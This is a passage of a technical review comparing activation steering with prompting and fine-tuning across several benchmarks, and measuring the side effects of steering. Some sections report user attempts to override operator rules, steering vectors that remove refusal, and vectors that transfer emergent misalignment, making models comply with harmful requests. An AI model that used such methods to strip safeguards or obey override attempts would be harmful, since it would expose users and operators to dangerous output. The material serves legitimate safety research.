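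The best version reads the host's activations for the user's request as well as the description. On unseen descriptions with the smaller Gemma 2 host, it scored 0.61 out of 2, compared with 0.37 for a version that read only the description. So the best vector for a concept seems to depend on the user's request. But running the second network takes far more computation than adding a stored vector, because the network is a trained copy of the host without its last stages. *On representation steering* estimates that adding a stored vector increases the host's computation by about 0.0002 per cent.

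| Method | Data for a new concept | Training for a new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | texts with and without it (144 in AxBench) | none |
| Sparse autoencoder | a feature with a suitable label | none, once the autoencoder exists |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 labelled texts | yes |
| RePS | 72 pairs of answers | yes |
| PSR | answers that follow an instruction (72 in AxBench, up to 1,000 per personality trait) | yes |
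| HyperSteer | a description | none, once the second network exists |

Yang and colleagues found that the difference of averages and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their effect with only a few training examples, although the difference of averages had a small effect even with the full training data. ReFT-r1 and PSR needed more examples.

### Choosing the stage and the strength

Sentiment vectors tend to work best in the middle of the network, where linear probes also read sentiment most accurately. Most of the mathematical theory about linear directions applies only to the network's last stage, as Lee and colleagues point out, so developers have to experiment to find where a vector works best.

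They usually find the strength the same way. In AxBench, higher strength always made answers less relevant to the user's instruction. At earlier stages, it also eventually weakened the concept itself. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) object that a search takes hundreds of steered answers for each vector, because a strength that suits one vector may not suit another. They train *α* and the direction together instead. For a host with *n* activations at each token, *α* starts in proportion to √*n* and the vector's entries start at around 1/√*n*, which keeps the size of the push stable in larger models. A developer still has to tune the training settings, but only once for each stage of a host.

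Bao and colleagues also apply the vector to just a few tokens of the prompt. The host stores its results for the prompt and reuses them to generate the answer, so the vector still affects the answer without the layer modifying the activations at each new token.

### Thirty-six writing styles

Most steering studies test a few traits, one at a time. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 vectors for writing styles on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. They used an existing form of the averaging method, so their study is an independent evaluation of it.

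For each style, they had the host answer everyday questions with instructions either to use or to avoid it, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. They then tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two stages, with five questions for each setting, and tested finer steps around the best result. They chose the setting that expressed the style most strongly among those with a coherence score of at least 75 out of 100.

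Even on questions like those used to build the vectors, some styles barely appeared or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, words in capitals, and formal and informal tone were among the ten most successful styles in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer format, conditional sentences and third-person narrative were among the ten least successful in both. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors work best for common styles that affect a whole text. Rhyme, for example, matters mostly at the ends of lines, but the vector acts on every token. Some results differed between the models; emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama.

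The researchers then used the vectors to write summaries and emails from source documents. Many styles became weaker, more often in summaries than in emails. Second-person narrative and header structure carried over poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger in both. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because one LLM judge rated the original answers from 0 to 100 and another rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Still, an operator who tunes a vector on short questions can't assume that it will work on a different task.

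Combining two vectors weakened both styles, even on the original kind of question. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| How the two vectors are combined | Qwen: style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength, overlap removed | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Full strength, different stages | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
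| Average of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Style scores were 16 to 40 points lower than when each vector was used alone. When four vectors were combined in tests on the summaries and emails, most methods produced no sign of the requested styles or moved the text away from them. Only the equal-length averages kept the text coherent.

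Averaging the vectors accounts for part of this decline. For Llama at layer 20, the equal-length method multiplies the average by 8, so each style gets a push of 4 with two vectors but only 2 with four. The total push also shrinks if the vectors point in different directions, which would explain why coherence rose as the researchers added styles. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that the strength probably needs to rise with the number of vectors. Their results show that an operator has to retune vectors when combining them, but not that four styles are incompatible. The incoherence at full strength suggests there is limited room to increase the push.

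### Models built with named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, built named concepts into Steerling-8B during training instead of searching a finished model for directions. The model has to pass its predictions through these concepts, and the score of each possible token is a linear function of how active they are. An operator can therefore change a concept's activity and calculate the immediate effect on the scores.

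*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates steering in Steerling-8B with the prompt "Things to know before you start". Without steering, the model continues with advice on installing computer games. Adding a concept such as tenancy law moves the text to that subject, and setting a concept's activity to zero removes its contribution. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in masked positions over several passes. The layer adds a concept only at positions that are still masked, so its influence fades as more positions are filled in.

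In the company's test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. Both scales apparently run from 0 to 2, so the concept was often weak or absent. The harmonic mean of 0.997 was calculated from these two averages, not answer by answer, so it isn't comparable with AxBench scores. Nguyen reports no comparison with a prompt or an ordinary steering vector.

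Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that concept control reduced the share of harmful prompts that produced harmful answers from 80 to 29 per cent. The method suppresses concepts linked to the harmful answer and also copies the pattern of concepts from a reply such as "I cannot help with that" onto a harmful prompt. The copying requires something to identify the prompt as harmful first, and at that point an ordinary filter could return the refusal. The post gives no figures for harmless prompts, so it is unclear how often the method would refuse them.

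Guide Labs also says that concept control did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples. But it fine-tuned a Llama model, not Steerling-8B, so the difference could come from the models rather than the methods. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning Steerling-8B and measuring refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

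## How do control layers compare with prompting and fine-tuning on the same tests?

A well-written prompt is hard to beat on tests that include all three approaches. The best activation methods can now make a model express a concept more strongly than a prompt does, but they also damage its answers and abilities more. Fine-tuning has mostly scored below prompting too, although these tests provided very little training data. Prompting looks weaker when a user tries to persuade the model to ignore its instructions.

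### AxBench put prompting first

AxBench (January 2025) was the first large test to compare prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on the same tasks. The model has to work a concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", into its answers to unrelated instructions. Wu and colleagues used sets of 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The trained methods had up to 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept. For prompting, another language model turned the description of the concept into an instruction. The table gives average scores from 0 to 2, which combine ratings for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

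| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages (DiffMean) | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that steering was "still far behind simple prompting and finetuning baselines". They included their own method, ReFT-r1, in the comparison and said only that it narrowed the gap.

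Prompting's lead over LoReFT came entirely from the 9B model, where prompting scored 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. On the 2B model, both averaged 0.71. Full fine-tuning was tested only on the 2B model, and on only 20 concepts, so its score of 0.676 should be compared with prompting's 0.71 on that model, not with prompting's 0.894 average across both models.

The fine-tuning category also looks stronger than it is because it includes LoReFT, a form of representation fine-tuning that edits activations and so counts as a control layer despite its name. SteerScope later classed LoReFT as a steering method. By that classification, an activation method came second in AxBench, ahead of both methods that train weights.

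Sparse autoencoders came last, even though each concept should have had a matching feature. The concepts were descriptions of features in autoencoders trained on these same models. The later work on choosing features showed that a better choice can recover much of the lost performance.

### Newer steering methods on AxBench's score

RePS came out four months after AxBench and shares four of its eight authors. In 2026, Bao and colleagues introduced vectors that act on only four tokens of the prompt. Both groups tested their own methods on AxBench's tasks. The table shows the overall scores, including those for a LoRA that Wu and colleagues trained with the RePS objective.

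| Host model | Prompting | RePS vector | LoRA, RePS training | Prompt-only vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.803 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.905 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.950 | not tested |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.982 | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 1.060 | 0.947 | not tested | 1.102 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the concepts differ between rows and the Gemma 3 models could write answers six times as long. RePS beat prompting only on the smallest model, and only at the tenth stage of the network. At the twentieth stage, RePS scored 0.606 and prompting scored 0.731. On the three larger Gemma models, prompting led RePS by 0.18 to 0.28.

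LoRA trained with RePS beat prompting on both stages' concept sets on the 2B model, so fine-tuning lost to prompting there in AxBench partly because of how the researchers had trained it. On the larger models, LoRA with RePS fell far behind prompting. Wu and colleagues say a more thorough search for training settings might improve those results.

The comparison gave steering an advantage. For each method and training objective, Wu and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on the Gemma 3 models, but they describe no similar search for better prompts. An operator who revised the prompt a few times might therefore find a wider gap between prompting and steering than the table shows.

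The evidence for matching prompting is strongest for prompt-only vectors, which beat it on the 2B model and on Qwen but lost to it on the 9B model. The margin on Qwen was 0.04 on 100 concepts, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Prompting scored about the same on the 9B Gemma model as on the 32B Qwen model, and Bao and colleagues infer from this that prompting stops improving as models grow. But those models come from different families and were tested on different concepts. In the Gemma 3 results, prompting kept a clear lead at both 12B and 27B.

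The win on Qwen also seems to depend on short instructions. In a sample of AxBench's tasks, instructions to Qwen averaged 13 tokens, so four tokens were a large part of the text. Bao and colleagues also steered Qwen on arithmetic problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, where prompting scored 1.47 overall and the prompt-only vector scored 1.08. Qwen solved 97 per cent of the problems without steering, 93 per cent with a steering prompt and 79 per cent with the prompt-only vector. It solved only 7 per cent with an ordinary vector that had the same training objective but was added at every token.

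Heyman and Vandeputte make a similar claim for PSR, which imitates a prompt's effect on the model's activations. In their own tests, PSR compared well with prompting on AxBench and on personality traits, but prompting was still better for precise formatting instructions. SteerScope later checked the AxBench result independently.

### When the user fights the instruction

Operators often want to keep something out of a model's answers, and steering compares best with prompting on this task. Wu and colleagues first tested suppression with requests that invited the unwanted concept. Prompting did better on the 27B Gemma 3 model, scoring 1.258 out of 2, while a RePS vector scored 1.031.

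They then wrote 20 rules like those an operator might put in a system prompt, and had the user tell the model to ignore them. Code checked whether the model followed each rule, and a judge scored relevance and fluency.

| Host model | Rule before the user's message | Rule after it | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

The larger model was worse at keeping to the written rule, perhaps because it was better at following instructions, including the attacker's. A user can't override a vector in the same way because it isn't part of the text. Bao and colleagues also found that prompting was the weakest method when users asked the model to leave out the target concept.

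On the 9B Gemma 2 model, the advantage depended on the stage. A RePS vector scored 0.952 at one stage and 0.518 at a later one, while the written rule in the prompt scored 0.561.

It is also unclear how far this result applies to current models. Wu and colleagues placed the operator's rule directly before or after the user's text, which gave little indication that one should take priority over the other. Developers now train many models to prioritise the system prompt, and GPT-5.4 followed it in 98 per cent of the conflicts in the IH-Benchmark test described earlier. The Gemma results are better evidence that prompting is fragile in models without such training.

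### SteerScope counts the side effects

AxBench measures damage only through relevance and fluency, so a method could score well on it while making the model worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak. SteerScope, from October 2026, also measures those effects. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models: 19 activation methods, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

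The table compares five of the methods on English instructions, with each adjustable method set to the strength that gave it the best average overall score. A-PSR is the version of PSR that acts at every stage of the network. Gains and losses are differences from the unsteered host model's scores, which are on scales from 0 to 2. Retention is the share of the overall gain that remains in four other languages.

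| Host and method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Overall gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2B model** | | | | |
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| **9B model** | | | | |
| Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
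| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.88 |

A-PSR beat the tailored prompt on overall gain for both models, which supports Heyman and Vandeputte's claim about AxBench's score. It did so by amplifying the prompt's effect. Yang and colleagues trained it to imitate the same written instructions that the prompting baseline used, then ran it at 2 or 2.5 times its normal strength. Prompts have no equivalent strength setting, so A-PSR had a tuning advantage in this comparison.

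A-PSR's lead also depends on having enough labelled examples. In a separate test with 24 per concept instead of 144, it gained 0.63 overall on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger, while the tailored prompt, which needs no examples, gained 0.79 and 1.06.

Counting the other side effects changes the comparison again. Over all 500 concepts, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, but the eleven side-effect metrics worsened by an average of 11 and 12 per cent of their scales, respectively. On both models, any activation method that expressed concepts more strongly than the tailored prompt also had a larger average side effect.

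No activation method beat the prompt on both concept prominence and side effects at once, which is a narrower finding than "prompting is better". An operator who needs the concept to be more prominent than a prompt can make it may reasonably choose A-PSR and accept the damage. An operator who is satisfied with the prompt's effect gains little from these methods, because exceeding that effect even slightly with any of them caused more side effects.

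A method can have high retention but a small gain. On the larger model, a linear probe's direction had the highest retention of any method, at 1.23, but its overall gain in English was only 0.21.

### How the weights affect the verdict

The average side effect weights all eleven metrics equally, so it can hide a large loss on one of them. A loss of fluency is especially easy to hide because only one metric concerns fluency, while five concern safety, bias or truthfulness and five concern abilities and following instructions. If a method turned fluent answers into gibberish, some of the other metrics would probably get worse too, but not the multiple-choice tests, which Yang and colleagues scored from the model's probabilities without having it write anything.

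Changing how much weight each side effect gets can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose a prompt worsens refusals of harmless requests by 0.10 and general knowledge by 0.02, while a vector worsens each by 0.08. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.06 for the prompt and 0.08 for the vector. If refusals get 90 per cent of the weight, the prompt's average loss rises to 0.092 and the vector's stays at 0.08. If the vector also expresses the concept more strongly, it is then better on both side effects and concept expression.

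When the metrics had random weights close to equal, the prompt remained unbeaten in this sense in all one million draws. When a few metrics carried most of the weight, it remained unbeaten in 89 per cent of draws on the smaller model and 92 per cent on the larger. The result is therefore robust for a general-purpose assistant, but less reliable for an operator who cares almost entirely about one metric and would do better to look at that metric alone. Yang and colleagues found that some activation methods beat the prompt on particular abilities.

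### Did fine-tuning get a fair test?

SteerScope tested full fine-tuning less thoroughly than any other method. To save computation, Yang and colleagues trained and tested it on 20 concepts instead of 500. The language test used only the text concepts among those 20, 13 for the smaller model and 15 for the larger, while the other methods were tested on 50. With so few concepts, two or three unusual ones could noticeably change the average.

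The training data are a more serious limitation. For each concept, the models were fine-tuned on 72 answers, all expressing that concept. The model that wrote those answers was instructed to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". A model trained only on such text would learn to put the concept ahead of the question, which may explain why full fine-tuning made answers so much less relevant. A developer who wanted a dependable product would collect far more examples and include ordinary answers.

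LoRA's overall gain was lower on the larger model than on the smaller one, and with 24 examples it fell to 0.09. Wu and colleagues saw the same decline from the smaller to the larger Gemma 2 model. Larger models don't generally learn worse from fine-tuning, so more likely the training settings were poorly suited to the larger model.

These tests show that a prompt is usually the better choice for someone with a few dozen examples and no time to tune. They provide little evidence about the kind of fine-tuning that companies use to train their assistants.

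### Methods that barely beat a random vector

SteerScope also shows that steering methods can perform poorly outside their developers' own tests. Ten of the 19 activation methods had an overall gain below 0.1 on the smaller model, and eight did on the larger one.

On the larger model, two recent methods with elaborate designs had smaller overall gains than a vector built from shuffled labels, which gained 0.03. Spherical Steering, which rotates the activations towards a direction instead of adding a vector, gained 0.02. AUSteer, which adjusts selected components by different amounts, lost 0.01.

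The methods may have failed because of the set-up. Yang and colleagues applied all single-stage methods at layer 20 and used them to insert concepts into open-ended answers, which may not be how their developers meant them to be used. Even so, an operator who had read only the original papers would have had little warning that the methods could fail so completely on a new task.

### Broad aims and exact words

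The type of target also affects which method works best. SteerEval tests each target at three levels of detail, for example sounding enthusiastic (the broad aim), using celebratory emphasis (the manner) and including "hooray" (the exact wording). Xu and colleagues wrote eight concepts at each level for each of personality, sentiment and language features, 72 in all, and tested them on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

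The table gives overall scores out of 4, averaged over the three models and the three kinds of target.

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three pairs of example answers | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| DiffMean | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad aims, both activation methods did about as well as a plain prompt but worse than a prompt with examples. Their scores fell only slightly when the target also specified a manner. A single direction can make a whole answer more cheerful, but it is poorly suited to producing a particular word. When the target specified exact wording, RePS lost more than half its score and DiffMean almost never succeeded.

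This helps explain why DiffMean did so badly on AxBench, where many concepts are narrow because they came from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features. Xu and colleagues also link DiffMean's poor results to narrow concepts. For a developer choosing between a prompt and a vector, results on similar targets are therefore a better guide than an average over hundreds of mixed concepts.

Steering's poor scores on exact wording are less of a problem in practice than they appear, because a few lines of code can check whether an answer contains "hooray" and request another if it doesn't. Steering is more useful for qualities that are hard to specify in a rule, and it came closest to prompting on those targets.

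SteerEval has no fine-tuning baseline, and each cell of the results for one model rests on only eight concepts.

### One setting for every situation

An operator usually chooses a steering strength once and keeps it fixed. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering methods remain reliable under that condition. They picked one strength for each method using calibration data, then applied three pass-or-fail tests: whether the method controlled the behaviour on ordinary questions, whether the model kept its general abilities, and whether control survived changes to the prompt. The multiple-choice questions covered behaviours such as refusal, flattery and seeking power.

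The detailed refusal results cover two activation methods, CAA (which subtracts averages) and ITI, on four models. All eight combinations failed the control test. CAA passed the abilities test on every model, while ITI failed it on all four. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the test with changed prompts.

The pass/fail verdicts make the control methods look worse than their scores do. ITI failed even though it raised Gemma 7B's accuracy on the refusal questions from 32 to 74 per cent. To pass, a method had to meet all three requirements: reach a set level, improve enough on the unsteered model and give stable results. An operator with different standards could reach a different verdict from the same data.

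A more serious problem with the changed-prompt test is that the models probably couldn't read some of the questions. One change encoded the question in Base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The average probability of the target answer then fell to between 0.46 and 0.51 for every model and method shown, roughly what guessing between two answers would give. If the models couldn't read the encoded questions, this drop is weak evidence about steering. The results include no unsteered baseline for those questions that could settle this.

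The one pass, CAA on Gemma 7B, seems to be an artifact of the scoring. Methods pass or fail on the smallest share of their original score that they keep, and Gemma passed because steering had achieved less on it to begin with. Its score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so it kept 83 per cent. On the smaller Llama model, CAA fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and failed because it kept only 66 per cent.

The milder changes Ding and colleagues tested, adding a role description or rewording the template around the question, are more informative. They changed the probability of the target answer by between −0.15 and +0.13, depending on the model, the method and the behaviour. So a strength tuned with one template may be too weak or too strong with another. The study doesn't show whether prompting or fine-tuning would have been less sensitive to these changes, because it compared activation methods only with each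 other.

### What the common tests leave out

All of these tests used small or medium-sized open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and many of the models date from 2024 or earlier. The results therefore don't directly establish a ranking for today's strongest models, though prompting may benefit from a more capable model. In Bao and colleagues' tests, a steering prompt lowered the 2B Gemma model's arithmetic accuracy by 18 percentage points and the 32B Qwen model's by less than 4. The two models differ in family as well as size, so this is suggestive at best.

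The tests also mostly measure whether a model expresses a concept, and give much less evidence of whether it acts on a value. SteerEval's personality targets come closest to testing whether a model acts on a value among the written tasks. On the Gemma model, RePS scored 3.48 for expressing personality in a specified manner, compared with 3.27 for the better of the two kinds of prompt. But a model can write about making one's own choices and still pressure a user into a decision. FaithSteer-BENCH includes questions about flattery and seeking power, where a model's choice of answer gives some evidence of its values. Picking an answer from a list is still much easier than behaving well over a long task in which nobody has named the relevant value.

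AxBench, SteerScope, SteerEval and FaithSteer-BENCH all leave out filters, guided decoding and outside controllers. One reason is that the concept score, which measures how clearly an answer mentions a concept, doesn't suit them. A guardrail classifier that blocks tax advice would score 0 because it doesn't express anything. A fairer common task would be to enforce a rule, such as the bank's ban on tax advice, with both ordinary customers and people trying to get around it. Researchers could then compare every kind of layer by how often it allows violations, how often it blocks harmless requests, how good the remaining answers are and how much delay it adds.

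Some developers have run partial comparisons. The test of the Stable Value Guidance Transformer compared it with a prompt, DPO and two activation methods, the study of LARA compared guided decoding with RLHF, and Anthropic measured how much its classifiers added to safety training. Each team had built one of the methods it tested. The studies also used different host models, attacks and measures of harm, so their results can't be combined into one ranking.

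## What else changes when a model is steered?

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others. In a test of 67 behaviours, each steering vector changed roughly 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. Some of these changes are unsurprising, such as a more thorough answer containing more examples. Others make the model more sycophantic or more likely to help with harmful requests.

### Why side effects occur

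A steering vector captures everything that its examples have in common, including things the developer didn't intend. Suppose a developer wants politer answers, and one activation tracks politeness while another tracks length. The polite examples happen to be longer, and they average (3, 5) on these two activations, while the rude ones average (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference, (2, 3), so it pushes harder towards length than towards politeness.

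Examples of equal length would give (2, 0), but this vector could still have side effects because directions for different concepts overlap. If later stages of the network detect deference along (0.6, 0.8), adding (2, 0) raises the deference score by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that this kind of overlap explains the side effects they measured, but they haven't tested it.

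### Nine kinds of safety behaviour

Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods, all from earlier work and some of it their own, on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They used 18 datasets covering nine "safety perspectives":

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with toxic statements about a group
- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes
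- intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the supplied text
- extrinsic hallucination, which invents facts
- social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers factual misconceptions and distorting a user's opinion when rewording it
- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

They steered the first five and measured the effects on the rest. For refusal, they removed the behaviour instead of strengthening it, because pushing models towards refusal tends to make them refuse everything. The refusal results therefore show the effects of a jailbreak rather than those of a safety measure.

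If *y* is the score on a dataset before steering and *y*′ the score afterwards, the two main measures are:

effectiveness = average of (*y*′ − *y*) / (1 − *y*), over the datasets for the steered behaviour

entanglement = √(average of (*y*′ − *y*)²), over all the other datasets

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 0.5. If three other scores change by 0.02, −0.01 and −0.20, the entanglement, which is the root mean square of these changes, is 0.116. Their average, ignoring signs, is 0.077. The entanglement is higher because squaring gives more weight to large changes. SteerScope's combined side-effect score can hide such changes.

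The table shows average entanglement in percentage points, leaving out political views because neither direction is worse.

| What the vector does | Social behaviours | Moral judgement | Epistemic integrity | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes refusal | 12.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Reduces hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Reduces bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

The entanglement score includes improvements as well as damage. Of 990 measured changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and the rest were zero. The harmful changes were larger and made up 84 per cent of the sum of the squared changes.

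Side effects also varied between models. Vectors meant to reduce hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left by up to 28 per cent and Llama's to the right by up to 25 per cent. Steering Llama towards better moral judgement produced gains of up to 21 per cent, but two of the methods also made it more biased. An operator therefore can't assume that a vector for one value will improve related values.

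In the table, steering appears not to harm reasoning, but the models answered those questions with a single token, so the results are weak evidence about problems that need several steps. In Bao and colleagues' test, an ordinary vector tuned to express a concept badly damaged a model's arithmetic.

### Steering only when a condition is met

A control layer can reduce side effects by steering the model on only some prompts. In conditional steering, the layer measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and a stored "condition vector", and steers only if the result is on the chosen side of a threshold. A layer that steers against hallucination could then skip requests for poems.

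Siu and colleagues compared this with their standard setting, which rejects any vector that changes next-token probabilities too much on everyday instructions. Without that check, steering was more effective on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering also omits the check, but on refusal it kept the full effect while entanglement stayed close to the standard level. On hallucination it was usually the most effective setting and added only a little entanglement.

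The layer worked less well for bias, where the test questions resembled everyday instructions and it steered prompts it should have left alone. It also did not prevent the side effects of steering Llama against intrinsic hallucination, which still left the model partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgement.

Most of the benefit probably comes from leaving the prompts in the other tests unsteered. This helps an operator who receives many kinds of requests, but it doesn't show that the steered answers have fewer side effects.

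### A matrix of 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) examined a much longer list of behaviours, including taking the initiative, using analogies, showing empathy and detecting harmful intent. They computed a vector for each behaviour by subtracting averages. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour.

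They ran each vector on 96 prompts at five strengths, with four answers at each. This produced about 128,000 answers per model, and an LLM judge scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores across strengths. The side effect is the average slope multiplied by the width of the range of strengths.

Suppose steering with a thoroughness vector at strengths of −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04 gives average initiative scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 5 and the range of strengths is 0.08 wide, so the side effect is 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 points. Going from no steering to full strength would add 0.2 points, because the range also includes steering in the opposite direction.

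Some apparent effects in such a large matrix will be due to chance. Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 pairs of behaviours on the smallest model, and about 170 would pass an ordinary significance test even if steering had no side effects, so they used a stricter test that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5 per cent. They also built the matrix twice from separate halves of the prompts, and the two versions ranked the effects similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. In a small check, steering with random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007.

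Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs passed the stricter test, with a median effect of 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest effect on the smallest model was a 1.09-point increase in initiative when it was steered towards clear explanations of policy.

Some of these effects are related. A single pattern, in which answers become more elaborate or terser, explained about 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed this pattern.

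The judge is the weakest part of the study. A second judge from another model family agreed with it closely, but human ratings gave it limited support. Without seeing the judge's scores, one of the researchers corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for answers on 15 important behaviours. The corrected ratings reached the target correlation of 0.70 with the judge's scores for only four of those behaviours.

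### Can developers predict side effects?

Developers sometimes compare two steering vectors to predict whether steering one behaviour will affect the other. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best variant explained 23 per cent. Similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict the effect on refusal, so low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

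When two traits affect each other, whether one increases or decreases the other often depends on which is steered. On the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results.

Their own method estimates how later stages of the network will transform a steering vector *v*. It learns from unsteered text a matrix *W* that converts activations at the steered stage into activations a few stages later, and a linear probe *r* for each behaviour that detects it at that later stage. The predicted side effect of adding *v* is (*W* *v*) · *r*. If *v* is (1, 0) and *r* is (0.2, 0.6), their dot product is 0.2, which suggests that the behaviour will increase. But if *W* turns *v* into (0.5,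 −1), the prediction is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, a decrease.

The method correctly predicted the direction of 68 to 78 per cent of the side effects it ranked in the largest tenth, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting which side effects would be large than a baseline based only on which behaviours steering tends to affect. The tests covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Because about a quarter of the predicted directions were wrong, such forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first but can't replace testing.

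### Vectors taken from fine-tuned models

Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether a steering vector could transfer this effect to a model without that fine-tuning.

The researchers fine-tuned a model with LoRA on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They then gave the same requests, without the answers, to the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the differences in their activations. They added three times this average difference to the original model at two to four stages near the middle of the network, while it read the prompt and generated the first few tokens.

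The table gives results on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests. It shows the percentage of answers that were coherent and got the highest harm score from an LLM judge.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
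| Gemma 3, 12B | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

The harmful behaviour spread far beyond programming, to subjects such as financial advice and political campaigning. Vectors from models trained on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice had similar effects on the 27B Qwen model.

A control experiment shows that not every vector extracted this way has the same effect. When Cao and colleagues trained the 27B model on secure code and extracted a vector in the same way, steering with it produced no harmful answers, and nearly all were coherent. Fine-tuning on secure code did weaken the model's refusals, and 15 per cent of its answers were harmful, but steering with the vector didn't reproduce that effect.

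The evidence that steering is more dangerous than fine-tuning is weaker. The vector tripled the average change in activations, but the fine-tuned model had no such amplification. The results are also sensitive to the settings. On another set of harmful requests, the paper reports both 23.3 and 33.6 per cent for what seems to be the same model, strength and stages, compared with 19.8 per cent for fine-tuning.

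The tests measured compliance with harmful requests, so they show that the model became less likely to refuse, but not that it acquired harmful aims. The training data were also deliberately bad, so the results are weak evidence about a vector built for a customer service tone. But Cao and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues in which vectors for ordinary purposes, such as keeping to an output format, also made jailbreaks more successful.

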